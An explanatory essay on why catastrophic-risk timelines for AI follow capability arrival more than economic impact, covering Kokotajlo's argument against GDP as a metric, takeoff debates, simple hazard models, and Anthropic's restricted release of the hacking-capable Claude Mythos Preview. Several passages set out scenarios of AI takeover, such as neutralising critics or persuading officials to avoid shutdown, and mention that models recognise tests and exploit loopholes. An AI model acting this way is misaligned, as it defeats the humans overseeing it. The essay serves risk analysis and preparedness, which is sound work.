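# Why catastrophic-risk timelines for AI track the arrival of capabilities more than economic impact

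## The stages between a new AI capability and its economic effect

General-purpose AI systems are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Some of the same abilities could help a person break into a power grid or make a weapon, and a system that works for days without supervision could act against the wishes of the people who run it. Researchers, companies and governments that prepare for such catastrophes depend on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability or effect on the world.

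A new AI capability and its economic effect usually arrive at different times. A company can have a system that does something dangerous while nobody outside the company has heard of it, and the same capability may take years to show up in productivity or wage figures. The claim that catastrophic-risk timelines track the arrival of capabilities more than economic impact means that the date a capability arrives is the better guide to when the danger starts.

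### From training to the economy

Training has two main parts, pre-training and post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training as feeding a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers alternate between refining the model and testing it until they are satisfied. Engineers add tools, such as web access or the ability to run code, so that the system can take actions as well as answer questions.

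Capability arrival is the date on which some existing AI system can first do a given thing, whether or not anyone outside its developer knows or has access. The definition refers to systems rather than models because a model that fails at a task alone may manage it with better tools or more computing time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) notes that extra computing power at the time of use can raise a model's effective abilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest. Capability arrival can therefore come after training has ended. It can also go unnoticed. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that dangerous abilities could escape detection as a result. In practice, people know the date of the first demonstration,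 which may be later than the date the ability arrived.

The company that builds an AI system is usually its first user. This internal deployment, for example for coding or research, can happen before release or without it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and some never to be released. According to the 2026 update of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal study, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used inside their companies before the public could use them. Internal deployment can also overlap with training. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

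The developer may next give selected outside organisations access to the model (a restricted release), and then let any customer use it or anyone download it (a public release). Once anyone can download the model, which makes it an open-weight model, the developer can no longer withdraw it or restrict its use.

Adoption is the spread of a technology into the routine work of people, firms and governments, and for AI it is very uneven. According to figures compiled in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates used AI tools, compared with under 10% in many lower-income countries. Within the United States, reported use ranged from 1.4% in construction and agriculture to 18% in the information sector.

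The last stage is economic impact, meaning measurable change in output, productivity, wages or employment caused by AI. Individual workplaces can change a good deal without a visible effect on national figures. The same survey, whose evidence ends in late 2025, reports productivity gains of 15 to 30% in most workplace experiments, yet national studies of Denmark and the United States found no discernible effect on overall employment.

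### An invented model, with dates

Suppose a company trains a model named Heron that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. The details below are invented.

| Stage | Date | What happens | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 11 January 2027 | Pre-training begins | Nobody yet |
| Capability arrival | 20 May 2027 | An intermediate version, with ordinary coding tools, could break into a major operating system; nobody has asked it to | A few dozen researchers |
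| Internal deployment | 3 June 2027 | Engineers across the company start programming with Heron | About 2,000 employees |
| Restricted release | 9 August 2027 | Forty organisations that maintain important software get access and start fixing flaws | The employees and several hundred outside specialists |
| Public release | 15 November 2027 | Anyone can buy access, behind filters that refuse most hacking requests | Millions of customers |
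| Adoption | Spring 2029 | A quarter of large firms use Heron's successors for routine security work | Most software teams |
| Economic impact | Early 2030 | Statisticians detect faster productivity growth in the software industry | Most software teams |

The company's testers discover the ability on 24 June, five weeks after it arrived and three weeks after engineers began working with the model. Customers get Heron almost six months after the ability arrived, and the statistics change more than two and a half years after it arrived. By then the company has retired Heron, so the last two rows refer to the ability and the later models that share it.

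In practice, the stages do not always happen in this order. Internal deployment comes first if staff are already using an early version of the model when the ability appears. Public release can also come first. Someone may build better tools around an already released model and find that it can do something new, in which case every customer has the ability on the day it arrives.

The order also holds for only one ability at a time, so the economic impact of one ability can come well before a more dangerous one arrives. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a "turbocharged economy" path, on which limited AI systems speed up growth and put many people out of work before an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid improvement driven by AI doing AI research. On its "silent" path, AI has only modest effects on the world until that explosion.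 Forethought does not find the arguments for planning mainly around the silent path very compelling.

### Two meanings of "transformative AI"

Much of the forecasting literature is about when "transformative AI" will arrive. Some definitions of the term depend on what AI has done to the world, and others on what it could do.

Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and grantmaker who helped to popularise the term "transformative AI", has defined it both by its effects and by its capabilities. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) gives his definition as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody can date the arrival of AI in this sense until the transition is under way. On his blog, Cold Takes, he wrote of AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", a description that a system might meet before it had changed anything.

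Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its capability, as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay about a possible point of no return after which people could do little to reduce the risk. Cotra explained the figure in a 2022 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and 1% after it. It is now 2 to 3%, so transformative AI could raise it to 20 or 30%. She added that developers might use such systems for other purposes, such as military ones. Nobody would then observe the full growth, but the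 AI would still be transformative under her definition.

Cotra's date is the first year in which economic growth would reach ten times today's rate if everyone used that year's AI wherever it was profitable. The observed date is the first year in which measured growth reaches that rate. Unless something other than AI speeds up the economy, the observed date cannot come earlier than Cotra's, and the gap between them is the time people need to sell, permit, install and build things. A forecaster can consistently give 2032 for Cotra's date and 2040 for the observed date if she expects this to take eight years.

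Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures the speed of AI capabilities separately from the speed of their economic impact. For capabilities, it measures the time from when AI could "readily" take over 20% of cognitive work to when it could take over all of it, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the change would be profitable and that organisations could make it within a year if they prioritised it. For impact, it measures the time between 5% and 20% annual GDP growth. Davidson calls economic metrics lagging indicators and says they may not show a change until long after dangerous capabilities exist. He also thinks the speed of impact is probably more important than the speed of capabilities, though harder to forecast.

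Timelines become confusing when people do not say which kind of date they mean. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra described a conference panel of about ten people. About seven of them expected artificial general intelligence by 2030, which the moderator had defined as AI that can do everything humans can do. Eight also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed them, some switched to a much weaker definition of the term.

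Careful forecasters also mix capabilities and effects in their thresholds. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord first describes his threshold as the point where AI could take over if it were misaligned (had goals that conflict with people's intentions), *or* has made half of all people permanently unemployable, *or* has doubled the pace of technological progress. But his own forecast, with a median of 2038, is for when AI could take over *and* is doubling the pace of progress. The first definition is met as soon as any one of its conditions is, while the second isn't met until both are. Ord says that his definition is loose, and his 80% interval, from 3 years to 100, is probably wide enough to cover the difference, but the choice of definition matters much more when asking whether danger comes before economic change.

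### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system. Once the ability exists, misuse requires at least someone with access, who need not be a customer. In Heron's case, that could be a malicious employee or a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Charnock and colleagues list insider misuse and theft among the risks of models that companies use internally.

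Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop or correct them. Other definitions are narrower. The one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard each would be to stop, and proposed three grades. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but can be contained at a cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The broad definition includes reversible cases, which are the only ones anyone will be able to study afterwards.

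An AI system has to be running before people can lose control of it, but developers run their models in training and in tests long before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a severe case: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. A company's own network can be such an environment. An agent that writes code for its developer, with access to the chips and to the training of its successor, has opportunities for harm that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that purely internal deployment could be dangerous, since agents good enough at AI research would bring other risky abilities sooner than outsiders expected. She would like companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months instead of waiting for a product launch.

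Some harms depend on wide adoption. In *passive* loss of control, people come to rely on AI so widely that they no longer steer important parts of society. Disruption of the labour market also requires many users. Analysts who expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies, place much of the danger at the adoption stage. The claim that risk timelines track the arrival of capabilities does not cover these harms.

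### The claim in a form that evidence can test

The risk from a dangerous capability begins when the capability arrives, and the later stages change how large the risk is and who can cause it.

The yearly risk from misuse at time *t* is roughly *R*(*t*) = Σ *pᵢ*(*t*), summed over everyone with access, where *pᵢ* is the small probability that person *i* deliberately uses the system to cause a catastrophe that year. Before the capability arrives, every *pᵢ* is zero. Afterwards the sum covers a few dozen of Heron's researchers, then 2,000 employees, then millions of customers. Filters and the repairs that the forty organisations make between August and November lower each *pᵢ*, so *R* can fall as well as rise.

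It is close to true by definition that catastrophic risk depends on the arrival of capabilities, since nobody can misuse an ability that does not exist. The claim that the risk is large enough to plan around in the months before public release and the years before economic impact could turn out to be false. Serious incidents during that period would support it, as would emergency measures by people who had seen the ability for themselves. The claim would be weaker if companies and customers had dangerous abilities for years and harm came only after wide adoption, or if the abilities proved useless without something scarce, such as laboratory equipment. Economic indicators might then be a decent guide to danger.

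Deployment still affects the level of risk. If every person with access to Heron were equally likely to misuse it, going from 2,000 employees to 20 million customers would multiply *R* by ten thousand, and only safeguards and better defences could bring it back down. For loss of control, Stix and colleagues base their preparedness scheme on where a system runs, what resources it can reach and what its operators permit it to do. Keeping a dangerous model off the internet makes it less dangerous, though it doesn't change when the capability arrived.

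## The argument that control could be lost before growth speeds up

In 2020 many AI forecasters measured AI progress by world GDP. Some used economic growth to date transformative AI, and some argued that it had to be at least five years off because AI had not yet affected growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued against both habits in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He thought that people could lose control of AI years before world economic growth sped up to perhaps 9% a year or more, about three times today's rate.

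### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo wants to forecast the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This can come well before anything looks like a catastrophe. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* describes a hypothetical superhuman system that its developer still keeps confined. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. A conquest might take years, but it is already too late to prevent one. In another of his examples, AI is still fairly weak, but companies make so much money from it that political opposition blocks any slowdown. He allows that people may lose their influence gradually over several years, so a single "point" is a simplification.

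Kokotajlo begins by claiming that faster growth would be an effect of AI capabilities. Fusion power or space mining could in principle speed up the economy, but he doubts that either will within twenty years. If AI brings about a point of no return, that will also be an effect of AI capabilities. Each effect requires its own set of abilities and follows them after its own delay. Kokotajlo therefore puts the burden of proof on those who expect the two effects to arrive together. They have to show that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the delays are about equal.

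There is good evidence that economic growth lags behind technology. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer require costly restructuring and may at first reduce output and employment. Nobody has comparable evidence on how long a point of no return would lag behind the technology, since AI has never brought one about.

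### Ways to lose control without a boom

In the most dramatic of Kokotajlo's nine scenarios, AI systems take over politically or militarily before the economy accelerates. The skills for politics or war may be easier to develop than the skills for transforming a whole economy. A takeover may also be quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, whereas raising world growth requires designing and testing new products and robots, building the factories and displacing established firms.

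Cost also matters, because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than workers before it can automate many jobs, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth the money to a political faction. Kokotajlo tells a story in which a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price the system can replace almost nobody, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and growth picks up only gradually afterwards.

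Neutralising opponents might be easy. When Kokotajlo wrote, the people worried about AI takeover were a small group who mostly wrote blog posts. If an AI's safety training had failed, the AI would only need to support the officials and executives who already believed the training had worked. A company or government project could do something similar with an AI that has no goals of its own, by using its latest models to win the argument against its critics. This scenario has aged worse than the others because there are now more opponents to neutralise. More than 100 experts contribute to the *International AI Safety Report* alone.

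Governments could also hoard the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might never be sold, so economic growth would stay ordinary. Those growth figures shouldn't reassure anyone, because the hoarding that kept growth ordinary would also make the situation dangerous.

Some of the scenarios involve no takeover. People might use AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and Kokotajlo points out that in 2020 dozens of actors could already cause one, while none could speed up world growth. Or research tools might improve so fast that a much more dangerous generation exists by the time an earlier one has spread through the economy. Scott Alexander's estimates in *My AI Opinions* fit this last case. His median is four years from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs until it is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years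 from the same starting point until it actually does half of knowledge work.

The essay gives no probabilities for any of these scenarios. Kokotajlo notes that having several makes it more likely that at least one happens, which is true, but someone could list just as many ways for growth to come first.

### Conquest before industry

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquest of much of the world. In the year 1000 it was unclear whose culture and values would come to dominate. By 1700, he thinks, it was fairly clear, and non-Europeans could do little to change it. European powers by then ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated to around 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

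Growth before 1700 was less ordinary than this suggests. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* looked at population, for which the records are better. The British population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by historical standards, then by 0.39% a year until 1700 and 0.76% until 1820. Someone watching the leading countries rather than the world total would have noticed a change. Kokotajlo replied that the change first became visible around 1700, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. But he conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought.

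The precedent is also weak because Europeans had the ships and navigation they used for conquest centuries before the steam engines they used to industrialise. AI might supply both kinds of ability within a few years of each other, and then we could infer little from the European case about which would come first.

### Growth as an early warning

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects growth to speed up first. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, would probably be slow, meaning that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%, so this takeoff is slow only relative to faster ones. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the definition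 beside an older one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in eight years takes growth of 9% a year, the rate at which Kokotajlo would say that growth had sped up.

Christiano's main reason is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build AI that is powerful enough to transform the economy before anybody builds AI that is overwhelmingly powerful. If it is worth spending some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that could radically transform the world, and collecting the profits in between. He also expects people to deploy AI faster as it becomes more powerful. If he is right, several years of very fast growth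 would give everyone warning that more dangerous AI was close.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a published conversation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, expected world GDP to stay on trend until an AI abruptly killed everyone. A large part of his reasoning was that regulation and slow institutions would hold growth back. He said people can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time on bureaucracy, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. He also expected research prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on the market.

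Christiano answered that before AI could outpace human researchers, humans and AI together would make progress twice as fast as humans alone. From there he expected AI's impact to take about a year to double, not weeks. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

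Even smooth progress might give little warning. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a small, fast-growing part driven by AI and a large part driven by everything else. AI then has no major effect on total output until it is nearly transformative. A commenter's reply gives an example. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling happens when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total then rises from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of human output and the total was about 1.01 times human output. The total therefore almost doubles over those four years, and a little human growth completes the doubling, so Christiano's condition is only just met.

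If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the economy's first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. If human output stayed constant, the economy would have grown by 12.5% over the previous four years, nearly all of it in the last year. AI progress is perfectly smooth in both cases, but people get less warning when it is steeper.

At the end of his essay, Kokotajlo considers an objection close to Christiano's view. The objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so growth should speed up at least somewhat before the first one. He replies that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large fraction of human tasks, say 30%, and that by then AI could plausibly do enough to cause at least one point of no return. This is a fair answer to the counting argument, because growth depends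 on the total across many tasks, while a point of no return needs only one sufficient combination of them. But it doesn't show that any such combination lies within the first 30%, which might include the skills for misleading a few officials but not those for winning a war.

Tom Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If the AI was aligned, he thought people would need about ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, because workers would resist and people would be cautious about handing over decisions. If a misaligned AI tried to seize power, he expected impact to rise faster than capabilities, because the AI would not wait for permission.

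Davidson nevertheless thought that AI would probably have large economic effects before it could disempower humanity. He put the chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year by then at about 15%. Adding $3 trillion would require automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be capable of more than 60% before it became that dangerous. His estimate conflicts with Kokotajlo's argument less than it seems to, because $3 trillion is roughly 3% of world output, and if it arrived over several years, annual growth would stay far below 9%.

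### The comparison as an inequality

Let *c* be the date when the abilities that could cause a point of no return arrive, and *h* the delay between their arrival and the point of no return itself. Let *g* be the date when the abilities that could speed up growth arrive, and *a* the delay while people adopt them. The point of no return comes first if

*c* + *h* < *g* + *a*

or, rearranged, if *c* − *g* < *a* − *h*. Dangerous abilities can therefore arrive later than useful ones and still do their damage first, as long as they are later by less than the difference between the two delays.

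In the invented cases below, the dangerous abilities always arrive two years after the useful ones. Only the delays change.

| Case | *c* + *h* (point of no return) | *g* + *a* (faster growth) | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 2031 + 2 = 2033 | 2029 + 8 = 2037 | Point of no return, by four years |
| Fast adoption | 2031 + 2 = 2033 | 2029 + 3 = 2032 | Faster growth, by one year |
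| Slow adoption, slow loss of control | 2031 + 7 = 2038 | 2029 + 8 = 2037 | Faster growth, by one year |

Christiano argues, in effect, that *g* comes well before *c* and that *a* is short and getting shorter. Yudkowsky thinks that *a* is long for any AI too weak to get around human institutions, and that *h* is close to zero for one strong enough to do so.

Alexander's estimates put the loss of control and the speed-up in growth close together. He measures both delays from the point when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so *c* and *g* are equal and only the delays matter. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work within three years of that point and a 50% chance within ten, and he gives the same odds for the point of no return. Growth would presumably speed up some time before AI did half of all knowledge work, which makes it more likely that growth speeds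 up first. In the scenario he considers most likely, growth explodes between the late 2030s and the early 2040s, at about the time people lose the ability to stop AI.

They roughly coincide, Alexander thinks, because a point of no return probably requires AI to have spread widely, unless it becomes extraordinarily capable first. Slower adoption would then delay the loss of control too, so *h* and *a* would rise and fall together. He sees persuasion as the easiest way around this requirement, since an AI that could talk people out of stopping it might not need to spread first.

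Kokotajlo says that "variance and uncertainty are on my side", but a small calculation shows that this is only partly true. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that the point of no return and the speed-up in growth will coincide, and her errors in *c*, *h*, *g* and *a* are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of two and a half years. The gap between the events then has a standard deviation of five years (√(4 × 2.5²)). The chance that they fall within a year of each other is only about 16%, so she should not use one to date the other. But the chance that the point of no return comes first is exactly 50%. Even if she expected it three years before the speed-up in growth, the chance that growth would speed up first would still be 27%.

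Uncertainty therefore makes growth a noisy proxy, but it doesn't show that danger must come first. Kokotajlo acknowledges in the essay that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates, but in a later review of the essay he said that it would probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does. That conclusion depends on how plausible one finds the scenarios. Christiano read the essay and discussed it with Kokotajlo, but was not convinced.

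At the end of the essay, Kokotajlo first answers the objection that a noisy proxy may be better than none. GDP is concrete and easy to measure, but he would rather have a vague definition of what matters than a precise definition of something else. To judge the speed of takeoff, he would look at whether smaller failures come first so that people can learn from them, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are at the frontier and how strange the world has become. Nobody can look these up, and two observers could easily disagree about most of them. In reply to another objection, he agrees that the market value of AI companies would be a significantly better proxy than GDP. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so they can move before adoption does, though investors cannot price a capability that a company has kept secret.

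### Access and the rate of harm

The inequality treats danger as an event with a date. Misuse could happen on any day after the ability arrives, so a rate describes it better. If everyone with access is equally likely to cause a catastrophe, the rate of harm is

*λ* = *N* × *r*

where *N* is the number of people or AI systems with access and *r* is the yearly rate for each. If *λ* stays constant, the probability of at least one catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*λT*). The figures below are invented and show only how the model works.

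| Case | *N* | *r* per year | *λ* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, before the capability arrives | Any number | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse, internal deployment | 2,000 employees | 1 in 1 million | 0.002 |
| Misuse, public release with strong safeguards | 20 million customers | 1 in 1 billion | 0.02 |
| Misuse, public release with weak safeguards | 20 million customers | 1 in 100 million | 0.2 |
| Loss of control, the developer's research agents | 500 agents | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 |
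| Loss of control, customers' agents | 1 million agents | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |

The chance of catastrophic misuse is a little under 0.1% over five months of internal use. Over the first two years after public release, it is about 4% with strong safeguards and 33% with weak ones. With these numbers, most of the misuse risk comes after release, so a government that cared only about misuse could reasonably concentrate on the conditions of release. It could not wait for economic statistics, which may take more than two years to show any effect.

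For loss of control, the invented figures give the opposite result. Customers have two thousand times as many agents as the developer, but the developer's agents carry five times the total risk because each one can reach the chips and training systems that a customer's agent can't. Different values of *r* could reverse this, and nobody has measured *r* for either group.

Multiplying by *N* also assumes that the actors are independent, which is tolerable for people but not for copies of a single model. If training has given one copy a hidden flaw, every copy has it, and they may all act on it in the same circumstances. Much of the risk then comes with the first few hundred copies, and the next million add less than the formula implies.

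In the hazard model, *h* also depends on how many systems are running and what they can reach. When *λ* is constant, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1/*λ*, which is 200 years for the 500 research agents in the table. If the developer ran 50,000 of them with the same access, and they behaved independently, the average wait would fall to two years. A company that automates its own research could therefore shorten *h* a great deal without selling anything.

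## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking ability before public release

Heron's invented timetable has a close real counterpart. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because of how well it could hack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model on 7 April, said it could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so a company that only wants to improve a model's coding may also improve its hacking. According to Scientific American (2026), no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

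### From internal use to tiered access

Claude Mythos Preview had its hacking ability before Anthropic announced the model, though the exact date is unclear. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that it had spent the past few weeks using the model to look for flaws, and that many partners had already had it for several weeks. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The software developer Simon Willison looked for the fix and reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that OpenBSD's maintainers had published a matching one on 25 March. The model must have found the flaw earlier, since people had to check it, report it and write the fix.

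The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined Anthropic's documents on the model in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before letting the model work as an agent more widely within the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only in the monitored internal use that followed. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so outsiders who waited for a product launch would have missed them.

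| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | OpenBSD publishes a fix for a flaw that the model found | −13 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing, with 12 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | 0 |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports that it and its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws | 45 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more organisations | 56 |
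| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals | 182 |

The launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The other organisations build or maintain software that many people depend on. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added organisations from more than 15 countries, working in power, water and healthcare. That month the US government issued an export-control directive ordering the suspension of all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

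By October the programme covered newer models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests, though security professionals still had to qualify for it. Anthropic had said from the start that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so it deployed the model internally and then released it to a restricted group, but not to the public.

### What independent testers found

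The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own trials in April. In some, a model had to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions of this task before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

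A harder trial, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that the attacker must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network was an easy target in some respects. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it initial access. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would get through good defences. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment.

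A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). So the withheld model kept improving under the same name and gained at least one ability after the announcement.

### The sceptics

Scientific American found outside experts divided between those who saw a major break and those who saw an expected step down an already troubling path. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, had not been able to try the model, but in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* he bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say" and pointed to the arguments of Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic also had a commercial motive. Willison grants that calling your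 own model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution to be warranted. The results from AISI, which has no model to sell, make it hard to dismiss the announcement as publicity.

Another objection is that automated bug-finding was already superhuman. Security teams have long used programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs, faster than any person could, and record what makes it crash. But fuzzers miss some flaws, and Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it.

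To turn a crash into an attack, someone also has to work out whether the flaw is useful and then build an exploit, which used to take a scarce expert. Willison quotes Anthropic on an experiment that tested this step with flaws Firefox's developers had already repaired. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

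The sceptics have a better case when they doubt that April was a sudden break. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, said that AI-written bug reports had been junk until about a month earlier, when they became good. A maintainer of curl, another widely used program, was spending hours a day on such reports. Most of them presumably came from people using models already on the market. Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Much of the bug-finding ability was therefore already public, and Anthropic withheld the most advanced part, especially the ability to build exploits.

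### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, had already proposed treating the delay between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer. This is a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she observes that the best model of the day costs more and more to train, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper once someone has reached it. A task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Trying to keep a fixed ability from everyone permanently would therefore become more invasive and less effective over time.

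The buffer grows if developers delay wide availability, or if forecasters see the ability coming and start preparations sooner. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very fast, and that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against loss of control, where there is no comparable experience.

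For software flaws the condition for being ready in time is easy to write down. If defenders learn of the ability on date *k* and attackers get it on date *w*, the repairs are in place only if

*f* + *v* + *p* + *u* ≤ *w* − *k*

where *f* is the time needed to find the flaws, *v* to verify and report them, *p* to write the patches and *u* for users to install them. Mythos Preview made *f* much shorter, while the other three still depended mostly on people.

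Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects shows where the work piled up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives these figures for flaws of high or critical severity, as of 22 May:

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model flags a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| People check it | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is real and serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 530 |
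| Maintainers patch it | 75 |

The reports include 175 that Anthropic forwarded without checking, because some maintainers preferred that. If the unchecked flaws hold up as often as the checked ones did, the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them. Many maintainers are volunteers. They were already dealing with poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

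Anthropic gives two innocent reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were still well within the 90 days that the industry customarily allows before making a flaw public, and Anthropic had probably missed some unannounced patches. But the count for flaws of every severity was no better. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put it at 1,596 disclosed and 97 fixed.

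Organisations that owned their code and had staff to work on it repaired flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Companies using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The buffer helped well-staffed organisations most. Volunteers might have benefited more from money for reviewers than from a longer buffer. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, managed access also allows time for triage and repair, but it slows the spread of a model's benefits.

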